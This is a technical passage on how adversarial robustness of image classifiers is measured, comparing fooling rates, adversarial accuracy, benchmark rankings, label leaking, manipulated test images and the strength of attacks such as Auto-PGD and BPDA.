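The word "fool" is in the title of *DeepFool*, but the paper does not use the term "fooling rate". It measures how large a change has to be to alter the model's label. The rate appears a year later, in work that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, did on a different kind of attack. They looked for a single small pattern that would change the labels of most images when added to all of them. Their "fooling rate", which they also call the "fooling ratio", is the share of images whose label changes:

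$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ for which } \hat{k}(x + v) \text{ differs from } \hat{k}(x)}{m}$$

Here v is the pattern, m is the number of images and k̂ is the model's predicted label. This measure doesn't use true labels, so it is the flip rate. With a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels on the ImageNet validation set, depending on the network.

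These figures are not enough to calculate either of the other scores. The pattern for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, changed 78.9% of its labels, so 21.1% of the images kept theirs. *DeepFool* gives GoogLeNet an error rate of 31.3%, so it labelled 68.7% of the images correctly without the pattern. The correct-only fool rate could therefore be anywhere from 69%, if all the images that kept their label were correctly labelled, to 100%, if they were all mislabelled.

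To measure adversarial accuracy, Mądry and colleagues run the model on the altered images and count the correct labels, as one would for any test set. They use the phrase "natural and adversarial accuracy" in a figure caption, but the column heading in their main results tables is just "Accuracy", with a row for each attack. Croce and Hein, among others, call the same quantity robust accuracy.

The two traditions use different definitions of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call an altered image a "prediction change" if the model labels it differently from the original, and a "corrupted instance" if the model's label differs from the original's true label. They point out that the two are nearly the same if the classifier is accurate. Classifiers are accurate on MNIST, where clean accuracy is about 99%, but were much less so on ImageNet in 2016.

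### One name, several formulas

Later authors took over the term "fooling rate" without always taking over the formula. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, kept it:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{pre-attack label}(i) \neq \text{post-attack label}(i))}{N}$$

They computed it on 10,000 ImageNet images that the networks had labelled correctly, so the correct-only formula would have given the same figures. Ding, Thakur and Li (2020), in *AdvFoolGen*, also divide the number of changed predictions by the total number of test images. They did not restrict the test set to correctly labelled images, and one of their target networks had a clean accuracy of 72.3%, so the choice of formula could matter a lot for that network.

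Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, studied attacks on models that recognise vehicles in radar images. They credit the term "fooling rate" to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but give a different formula:

$$\frac{\sum_{X \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{y}(X) = l \wedge \hat{y}(\mathcal{A}(X)) \neq l\}}{\sum_{X \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{y}(X) = l\}}$$

Here l is the true label, ŷ is the predicted label and 𝒜(X) is the image after the attack. The formula gives the correct-only fool rate, B/(A + B). Lemeire and colleagues also treat "attack success rate" and the "error rate" of Goodfellow and colleagues as other names for it, although that error rate is the share of altered images that the model mislabels, or 100 minus adversarial accuracy. The mix-up matters little in their case because their main target model had a test accuracy of 99.6%, and at that level the flip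 rate and the correct-only fool rate can differ by at most 0.4 points.

The way they average matters more. They compute the rate for each class and then take the mean of the class rates, so the conversion no longer holds if the classes have different numbers of correctly labelled images. Suppose an attack fools 50 of 100 correctly labelled images in one class and 40 of 400 in another. The class rates are 50% and 10%, with a mean of 30%, but the attack has fooled only 90 of the 500 images, or 18%.

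Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, define the fooling rate differently, as clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. In the table's terms this is (B − C)/N, or 31% in the example. It cannot exceed the model's clean accuracy, so even an attack that fooled a model on every image would score less than 100%. The accuracy of one of their models fell from 92.75% to 25.49% under FGSM, which they report as a fooling rate of 67.26%. The attack fooled that model on at least 72.5% of the images it had labelled correctly.

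The confusion extends to accuracy. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library that tests models under attack, distinguishes "robust" performance, measured on all samples, from "adversarial" performance, measured only on samples the model predicted correctly before the attack. By these definitions, the 1,000-image example has a robust accuracy of 49% and an adversarial accuracy of 480/800, or 60%. Most papers treat the two terms as synonyms.

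The HEART page also recommends subtracting either robust accuracy or adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy as an indication of robustness. This makes sense for robust accuracy, which is a share of the same images as clean accuracy, but not for HEART's adversarial accuracy, which is a share of only the images the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 70% and an attack fools it on a tenth of the images it had right. Its adversarial accuracy in HEART's sense is 90%, so the difference is minus 20 points, which a reader could take to mean that the attack had improved the model.

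The table below puts the formulas side by side, with the values they give for the example.

| Fraction | Value | Name, and who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| (A + C)/N | 49% | "adversarial accuracy" (Mądry and colleagues); "robust" accuracy (HEART) |
| A/(A + B) | 60% | "adversarial" accuracy (HEART) |
| (B + C + S)/N | 45% | "fooling rate" (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Mopuri and colleagues); "fooling ratio" (Ding and colleagues) |
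| B/(A + B) | 40% | "fooling rate" (Lemeire and colleagues); "attack success rate" (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Zimmerli and colleagues) |
| (B − C)/N | 31% | "fooling rate" (Sun and Sun) |
| (B + D)/N | 51% | "attack success rate" (Wang and colleagues) |

A "fooling rate" for this one attack can therefore be 45%, 40% or 31%, and an "attack success rate" can be 51% or 40%.

### Which score to use

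Someone who plans to deploy a classifier mostly wants to know how often it will be right. Adversarial accuracy measures this because it counts every image the model has to label, including those it would have got wrong without an attack. But it assumes that every image is attacked. If attackers reach only a randomly chosen share q of the images, the expected accuracy is (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times adversarial accuracy. In the example, if one image in a hundred is attacked, the expected accuracy is 79.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 80%.

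The correct-only fool rate is better suited to studying attacks, because it measures how often an attack works on images the model would otherwise have labelled correctly. *RobustBlack* uses a success rate because its models differ in clean accuracy, and robust accuracy would have mixed this difference with the effect of the attacks. A correct-only rate does not show how many images the model labelled correctly before the attack, so it should always be reported with clean accuracy.

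The flip rate measures how stable a model's output is, whether or not the output is correct. It requires no true labels, so an evaluator can compute it on any collection of photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show their universal pattern working on mobile phone pictures as well as on ImageNet. When true labels are available, as in all the standard datasets, there is little reason to prefer the flip rate.

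None of these scores measures how bad the new label is. Mopuri and colleagues object that a fool rate counts a mix-up between two dog breeds the same as one between a dog and a vehicle, and about 12% of ImageNet's categories are dogs.

### Fixing success and measuring size

The scores so far fix a perturbation budget and count successes. Another family of scores requires success and measures how large a change it takes. *DeepFool* defines the robustness of a classifier at an image x as the length of the smallest change r that alters its label:

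$$\Delta(x; \hat{k}) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, that is 0.22 divided by 2.74, or about 0.080. The 0.044 in that section is the same kind of score under a per-pixel limit.

Deep networks are not linear, so the DeepFool algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label changes. This usually took fewer than three rounds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues score a model by dividing the length of each change by the length of the image and averaging over the test set. The result was 0.023 for one CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, so a change of about one five-hundredth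 of the image's length was typically enough to alter GoogLeNet's label.

Like any attack, DeepFool gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the model, so a poor search makes the model look more robust. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the same score for the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, they got 0.12, about five times the DeepFool estimate. DeepFool can also overestimate the smallest change, though to a lesser degree, because it stops as soon as the label changes and does not look for a smaller one.

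Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes a model mislabel an image. FAB steers each step back towards the original image, and after every success it moves part of the way back and tries again. It measures the distance to a label other than the true one, so an image that the model already mislabels needs no change. DeepFool starts from the predicted label, so it gives the same image a positive distance. Adversarial accuracy likewise depends on the true label, while the flip rate depends on the predicted one.

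When distances are measured from the true label, adversarial accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. One run of FAB therefore gives the accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein needed 31,900 seconds to measure five budgets with PGD and 12,093 seconds with FAB, both with 100 restarts. They note that PGD could be faster if it skipped images already successfully attacked at a smaller budget.

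*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of how researchers compare attacks, recommends plotting accuracy against the budget because papers use incompatible criteria. Some report the success rate at one budget and others the median size of a successful change. On the curve, the success rate corresponds to the point at the chosen budget, and the median, if taken over all images, is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

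Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead use MSE90, the smallest mean squared change per pixel value at which the attack succeeds on at least 90% of the images. For a classifier of vegetable seeds built on CLIP, a large pretrained vision model, MSE90 was 0.00000174 for images of 64 by 64 pixels and 0.000000173 for images of 400 by 400. On the 0 to 255 scale, these are typical changes of about 0.34 and 0.11, both less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Saving the altered images as ordinary 8-bit files could therefore undo some of the attacks.

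Any single number from the curve can mislead. Suppose changing one model's prediction takes a perturbation of at least 2/255 on half of the images and 20/255 on the other half, while changing a second model's prediction takes at least 9/255 on every image. The first model has the larger average distance, 11/255 against 9/255, but at the standard budget of 8/255 it keeps its predictions on only half of the images, while the second keeps them on all.

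## What images already misclassified do to the scores

Adversarial accuracy and the correct-only fool rate can rank two models differently for robustness, even with the same attack and budget, because images that a model mislabels before any attack lower only its adversarial accuracy. This hardly matters for a model with few errors, but a model with many errors can be at the bottom of a list ranked by adversarial accuracy and near the top of one ranked by the correct-only fool rate.

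### A reversed ranking on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks 99 CIFAR-10 models by adversarial accuracy at a budget of 8/255, using the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known attack has produced. Converting these figures into correct-only fool rates, as in the previous section, gives a second order. Four of the models show how far the two orders can differ:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Rank | Correct-only fool rate | Rank |
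|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, the leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1 | 21.3% | 1 |
| WideResNet-106-16, from 2021 | 88.50% | 64.58% | 15 | 27.0% | 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 79 | 49.5% | 83 |
| Five-layer verifiable network, from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 92 | 27.0% | 11 |

The five-layer network ranks 92nd by adversarial accuracy and 11th by fool rate. It labels 4,473 of the 10,000 test images correctly before the attack and mislabels 1,209 of those (27%) under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues labels 8,714 correctly before the attack and mislabels 4,310 of those (49%) under attack. That still leaves it with 4,404 correct labels, 1,140 more than the five-layer network.

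A model can lower its fool rate by misclassifying more clean images. Suppose someone altered the model of Mądry and colleagues so that it also misclassified the clean versions of all 4,310 images on which the attack succeeds. Its fool rate would drop from 49.5% to zero, but its adversarial accuracy would stay at 44.04% and its clean accuracy would fall to the same figure.

### Which ranking a user should want

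Someone who wants the most accurate model should compare expected accuracy, not fool rates. Expected accuracy depends on the share q of images that attackers reach. The model of Mądry and colleagues has higher clean and adversarial accuracy than the five-layer network, so it is the better choice for every value of q.

The five-layer network's training method makes it possible to prove, for many images, that no change within the budget alters the label, an advantage that neither score measures. RobustBench gives the network's provable accuracy as 32.24%, so its true adversarial accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%. For most other models, the reported adversarial accuracy is only an upper limit. A user who needs a guarantee might accept the network's lower accuracy, but its low fool rate is not a further reason to choose it.

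When one model has higher clean accuracy and another has higher adversarial accuracy, which is more accurate overall depends on q, the share of images that attackers reach. The eighth-ranked model, with 95.23% clean and 68.06% adversarial accuracy, is more accurate than the leader if q is below about 21.5%. The undefended network on the same list, with 94.78% and 0%, is more accurate than the leader if q is below about 1.5%.

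These thresholds hold only if all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the last threshold falls to about 0.15%. Carlini and colleagues point out more generally that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

The fool rate is more useful to someone who already runs a model and wants to know how many of its correct predictions an attacker could make wrong.

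### Three rules for choosing the images

Evaluators can keep every image and count a model's existing errors against it, drop the images that each model already misclassifies, or keep only the images that all the compared models label correctly. The choice can change which model ranks highest.

In an invented test set of 1,000 images, model X labels 900 correctly before an attack and still labels 540 of those correctly after it. Model Y labels 600 correctly before the attack and 420 of those after it. Both models are right about the same 580 images before the attack, and after it X is still right about 470 of these and Y about 415. If a weaker model, Z, is added to the comparison, all three are right about only 300 of the same images before the attack. After it, X is still right about 285 of these and Y about 265.

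| Images counted | X, correct after attack | Y, correct after attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| Those the model itself labelled correctly (900 for X, 600 for Y) | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| The 580 that X and Y both labelled correctly | 81.0% | 71.6% |
| The 300 that X, Y and Z all labelled correctly | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Y scores higher when each model's own errors before the attack are excluded, because X is still scored on 320 images that Y misclassified. X classifies only 70 of those 320 correctly under attack, which lowers its average.

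Both models are scored on the same images in the common subset, so X is ahead again. But the scores now depend on which other models are in the comparison. X's score rises from 81% to 95% just because Z is added. Scores on common subsets from two papers are therefore not comparable, and neither is close to the accuracy a user would see.

The scores rise because images that every model labels correctly tend to be easy. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) call an image "easy" if several classifiers trained on the same data agree on its label, which is almost the common-subset rule. They regard easy images as the simplest case of robust images, which keep their label under a small attack.

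To see how much the test set matters, Pestana and colleagues compared robust and non-robust ImageNet images on seven undefended networks. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), all seven misclassified every non-robust image but kept between 41% and 100% accuracy on the robust ones. Common-subset filtering has a smaller effect than this gap, because they chose the robust images for surviving an attack, which is a stricter condition than agreement between models. Still, the choice of images alone can move a model's adversarial accuracy from 0% to nearly 100%.

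Dropping misclassified images makes more sense in studies of attacks, such as *SoundBreak* (2026), which tests audio attacks on models that combine three kinds of input. It gives every attack on a given model the same images, but keeping all the images is safer when comparing several models. A paper that uses a common subset of images should at least state the subset's size and each model's clean accuracy on the full test set.

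### What an attack does to an image that is already wrong

An evaluator who keeps all the images must decide whether to attack the ones the model already mislabels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't attack them and count them as wrong. If the evaluator does attack them, the outcome depends on which label the attack pushes them away from.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0 for dog, 1.5 for cat and −1.0 for ship, so it predicts "dog". An attack on the true label lowers the cat logit relative to the others. The prediction stays "dog" or perhaps becomes "ship", so the image is still misclassified.

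An attack on the model's own prediction lowers the dog logit instead, and the cross-entropy gradient raises each other logit in proportion to its softmax probability. These probabilities are about 0.60 for dog, 0.37 for cat and 0.03 for ship, so the attack pushes about twelve times as hard towards "cat" as towards "ship" and may well correct the model's mistake.

Four quantities determine accuracy after an attack on all the images. Let A be clean accuracy, F_c the share of correctly labelled images whose label changes, and F_w the share of mislabelled images whose label changes. Let r be the share of those changed mislabelled images that get the true label.

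The correctly labelled images make up a share A of the test set. Any change of label makes them wrong, so they contribute A(1 − F_c) to accuracy after the attack. The mislabelled images make up 1 − A. A share F_w of them change label, and a share r of those become right, so they contribute (1 − A) × F_w × r. Together:

$$\text{accuracy after attack} = A(1 - F_c) + (1 - A)\,F_w\,r$$

In the 1,000-image example of the previous section, A was 0.80 and F_c was 0.40. The attack changed the predicted label on 130 of the 200 misclassified images, so F_w was 0.65. Of those 130 new labels, 10 were correct, so r was 10/130, or about 0.077. The formula gives 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.49, which matches the 49% in the example.

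The flip rate has the same two parts, A × F_c + (1 − A) × F_w. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) proves a worst-case version of this split. It also shows that adversarial risk, the share of images that an ideal attacker could get mislabelled, does not depend on how easily an attack can correct mislabelled images. An ideal attacker would never correct a mistake, so the second term is a side effect of the attack and not a form of robustness.

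The side effect can be large for weak models. Suppose an attack on the model's own predictions changes 40% of its wrong predictions, and 30% of the changed predictions are correct. The second term is then 12% of 1 − A. This adds 0.8 points to the adversarial accuracy of the RobustBench leader and 6.6 points to that of the five-layer network, which would move up from 92nd to 87th if the other models kept their scores.

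r depends on the number of classes (with two it is always 1), but it is rarely as low as it would be if the attack picked at random among the other labels. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), about 60% of adversarial examples were classified as one of the model's top three classes for the original image, and about 70% as one of its top five. When the model is wrong, the true label is often among those classes. One ordinary ImageNet network ranked the true label first on 78.4% of images and in its top five on 94.0%, so its top five included the true label for about 72% of the images it got wrong.

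### Label leaking

The ordinary network with those two accuracies comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which also reports a strange result. An ImageNet network trained on images altered by the one-step attack FGSM labelled FGSM images correctly much more often than unaltered ones, so an attack that pushes away from the true label had apparently helped the model.

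A(1 − F_c) can never exceed the clean accuracy A, so any accuracy above A must come from images that the model misclassified before the attack and classifies correctly after it. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM changes the pixels in a simple pattern that depends on the true label. They believed that a network trained on many such patterns learns to recognise them, which gives it a clue to the label.

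They also found the effect, on a much smaller scale, in Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier. It leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to notice next to the errors the attack caused.

Their explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that did not use the true label, and attributes it to one-step adversarial training. At some small budgets, a step meant to raise the loss lowered it slightly.

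Label leaking and most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an attack with many steps. They trained a network on a one-step attack that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 16/255, the network kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack but 1.5% against a many-step version.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended that evaluators replace the true label with the model's prediction. This stops the leak but creates the problem described above, because an attack on the model's prediction can push a misclassified image to the right label. Skipping misclassified images in the attack and counting them as wrong avoids both problems. On the remaining images, the prediction matches the true label, so the two versions of the attack are identical.

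### Test images altered in advance

The corrections so far have been accidental, but they can also be deliberate. *Facial Attributes* (2018) investigated whether some misclassified photographs of faces need only an imperceptible change to be classified correctly. Tao and colleagues pointed out that someone who supplies the test images could use such changes to make a bad model appear good. They call the altered images hypocritical examples and make them using PGD with the sign reversed, so that each step lowers the loss on the true label.

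At a budget of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network went from 94.4% accuracy to 100%. So did a network trained with random labels, which had 9.8% accuracy on the unaltered images. Adversarially trained networks resisted better, but the alterations still corrected a large share of their mistakes:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on hypocritical examples | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
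| CIFAR-10 | 84.08% | 96.92% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.19% | 84.87% | 63% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 47.23% | 71.95% | 47% |

The last column approximates the largest possible value of F_w × r for these models, since here the attacker is trying to correct as many images as possible. Tao and colleagues also found that moving a mislabelled image to its true label was much easier than moving it to another chosen label, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is further evidence that r is higher than chance.

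Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models against Two-faced Attacks*, extended the trick from clean accuracy to adversarial accuracy. They altered the test images within a budget of 8/255, and an evaluator then ran an ordinary PGD-20 attack on the altered images with the same budget. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a true adversarial accuracy of 51.72% on CIFAR-10 scored 82.81% on these images, compared with 78.58% on hypocritical examples.

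The method makes a two-faced image by alternating between two searches. The first finds the attack that most raises the loss on the current image, and the second adjusts the image so that the loss is low even under that attack. Repeating them moves the image to a point where nearby attacks tend to fail.

A perfect attack would succeed on every image that the model originally mislabelled, even after the alteration. The attack has the same budget as the alteration, so it could always restore the original image. Against a perfect attack, two-faced images can therefore raise measured robustness to clean accuracy but no higher.

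Zhou and colleagues' results fit this limit. They tested eight RobustBench models, and for the seven whose clean accuracy the leaderboard identifies clearly, the inflated score was between 0.3 and 5 percentage points below clean accuracy. One model's score rose from 57.41% to 85.00%, just below its clean accuracy of 85.34%. Nearly all the images that these models had labelled correctly appeared robust.

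The alterations also worked on models they were not made for, though less well. Two-faced images made with a WideResNet raised the ResNet-18's score from 51.72% to 71.62%. The attack is a laboratory demonstration, and anyone using a public test set can defeat it by checking the images against the original files. The risk is greater for an organisation that tests on images collected from the internet or supplied by someone with an interest in the result.

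### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Adversarial training makes a model mislabel more images even without an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this effect for 186 robust models from four RobustBench lists by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary ("vanilla") model from that of each robust one. Bunzel argues that robustness papers usually omit this comparison, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

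The result depends on the ordinary model used for comparison, so Bunzel used several. They include the best and the median published model for each dataset, the best model available in the year the robust model was published, and one with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average gap for two of these. The last column, calculated from the averages, is the share of a robust model's errors under attack that it would have made anyway.

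| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture | Errors made without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | 49% |
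| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | 50% |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, about half of the average robust model's errors under attack have nothing to do with the attack.

The gap to the best ordinary model mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with differences in architecture, so the gap to a similar architecture is the better estimate of that loss. It is still approximate, because for 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, and Bunzel substituted a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.47 to 13.96 points, but just ten models remain.

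The baseline accuracy also depends on its source. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists 94.78% for a model with the same architecture. Four of the 98 "robust" CIFAR-10 models have an adversarial accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

The five-layer network with the eleventh-best fool rate has the largest gap on CIFAR-10, 54.77 points. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second, because an attack adapted to its unusual design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

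The gap in average clean accuracy between robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models has narrowed. For models published in 2019, the average was 86.99% on CIFAR-10 and 62.56% on ImageNet. For models published in 2024, it was 91.42% on CIFAR-10 and 77.35% on ImageNet.

The choice of baseline also changes the earlier calculation of when a robust model is worth using. Compared with RobustBench's own ordinary network, the leading robust model was the better choice once attackers reached about 1.5% of images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 99.50% clean accuracy. If its accuracy under attack is zero, as is typical of undefended networks, the robust model is better only when attackers reach more than about 7% of images.

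## Why the number of steps does not fix the strength of an attack

A successful attack proves that a model can fail on an image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still find an adversarial example within the same budget. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard tests do not let a user tell which.

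Adding steps often does little to lower the bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-100 model on the RobustBench list, a combination of two networks, has a clean accuracy of 85.21%. In tests by Doldo and colleagues, its accuracy was 44.93% after 1,000 steps of PGD, barely less than after 500. RobustBench reports 38.72% for the same model under AutoAttack. At least 621 of the images the model still classified correctly after 1,000 steps were therefore not robust.

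### Step size

Rajhans and Khawarev ran ten-step attacks on security data, and the attacks grew stronger with every increase in the step size. With small steps, an attack may never use the whole budget, and with large ones it can jump back and forth over the point where the loss is highest.

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes, from twice the budget down to a hundredth of it. The loss tended to level off below the best value they could reach by other means. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, and designed Auto-PGD, which changes its step size as it runs:

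1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed to each pixel.
2. Take a PGD step, then blend it with the previous move, using three quarters of the new move and one quarter of the old one.
3. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.
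4. After halving, go back to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The user chooses only the number of steps. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Between steps 22 and 41, the loss has to rise in at least 15 of the 19 steps for the attack to keep its step size. In a 1,000-step run, the first checkpoint comes at step 220, so a longer run also searches more widely before it can reduce its step size.

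Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed setting and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Replacing the cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the logits made a much larger difference, lowering Auto-PGD's average to 48.53%.

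### The loss function

The cross-entropy can fail because its gradient depends on the scale of the logits, although the predictions do not. Suppose someone multiplies all of a model's logits by a constant c. Their order stays the same, so the model gives every image the same label as before. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L_c = c \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^{(c)} \left( \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y \right), \qquad p_k^{(c)} = \frac{e^{c z_k}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j}} \le e^{-c\,m}$$

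where m is the margin and the image is correctly labelled, so m is positive. The bound holds because the sum in the denominator is at least as large as its true-class term. Each part of the gradient therefore shrinks at least as fast as c times e^(−cm), which tends to zero as c grows.

The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 2, 1 and −1, a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.259 for "dog". With c = 10, that probability is about 0.000045. With c = 1,000, it is about e^(−1000), which a computer stores as zero in 32-bit precision.

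PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one. But if rounding turns the gradient into zero, its sign is also zero and the pixels stop moving. The image then stays the same no matter how many more steps the attack runs.

Croce and Hein found that the gradient of a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and others was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD broke few images until they divided the logits by a constant. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss still left the model with 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 40.22%.

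Defensive distillation, an older defence, trains a network so that its softmax outputs are pushed towards 0 or 1. Pintor and colleagues repeated its original evaluation on 100 test images and measured 95% accuracy. When they changed the attack to use the logits instead of the softmax outputs, accuracy fell to 1%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 99%, because a better step size cannot help when the gradient is zero.

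The margin does not have this problem under a per-pixel limit, because multiplying the logits by c multiplies its gradient by c and leaves the signs alone. Croce and Hein went further and removed the scale altogether. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here m is again the margin, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest, so the loss needs at least three classes. The loss for the cat photograph is −1/3, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 does not change it.

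The choice of loss can greatly change the strength of an attack. A CIFAR-10 model that Pang and others published in 2020 has a clean accuracy of 93.52%. Under Auto-PGD, its accuracy was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with a targeted version of the DLR loss.

Logit-based losses can also fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that adds a "reject" class for suspicious images, and found that Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 20% with the DLR loss. Far from the training data, this model gives nearly equal scores to all classes, so the denominator of the DLR loss is close to zero. On another defence that rejects images, accuracy was 3% with the cross-entropy loss and 68% with the DLR loss.

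*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, a 2026 paper by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, combines the two losses. The attack uses the cross-entropy for its opening gradient and DLR from then on. A refined version adds a few preliminary steps that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit. Every attack in this table runs for 100 steps, and the targeted one does so once for each target class:

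| Auto-PGD with | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | SVHN, WRN-28-10 | Time on the CIFAR-100 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 48.12% | 68.27% | 1,106 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 43.92% | 66.21% | 1,103 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 43.14% | 65.11% | 1,103 s |
| The same with preliminary steps | 67.44% | 42.88% | 64.72% | 1,107 s |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 42.70% | 64.02% | 6,343 s |

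The refined hybrid came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on eleven of the twelve models compared, and it needed about a sixth of the computation on the CIFAR-100 model here. On the SVHN model, the gap was 0.70 points. The reverse order, with DLR first, was clearly weaker.

Doldo and colleagues attacked apparently the same CIFAR-100 model with 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which left it with 48.19% adversarial accuracy. Auto-PGD with the same loss got almost the same result in 100 steps, while changing the loss lowered accuracy by more than four points. Running PGD for longer would not have made up this difference, because it had already entered a loop on most of the images the model still classified correctly.

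### Restarts

Random restarts help when the loss has several peaks and the attack climbs one of the lower ones, as on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues.

Random starting points matter less on typical robust CIFAR-10 models. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched them on and off in AutoAttack for three such models. The attack's success rate usually changed by 0.1 percentage points or less, and not always in the same direction.

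Restarts can also make up for a weaker attack, but they require more computation. Qin and others tested their own CIFAR-10 model with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, up to 36,000 steps per image, and reported an accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84% on the same model with far less computation. Restarts don't help, however, if the gradient is zero at every starting point.

### Gradient masking

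Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Extreme logits can cause it, as can a component with no useful derivative, such as a step that compresses the image as a JPEG before classification. The rounding in that step makes its output jump or stay constant as a pixel changes.

The original test of one JPEG defence ran the full system on images made by attacking the network without the compression. Pintor and colleagues repeated this test and got an accuracy of 74%. They then used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real compression when computing the prediction but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The approximation works because a compressed image looks much like the original. BPDA, together with a loss designed to produce a confident mistake, lowered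 accuracy to about 1%.

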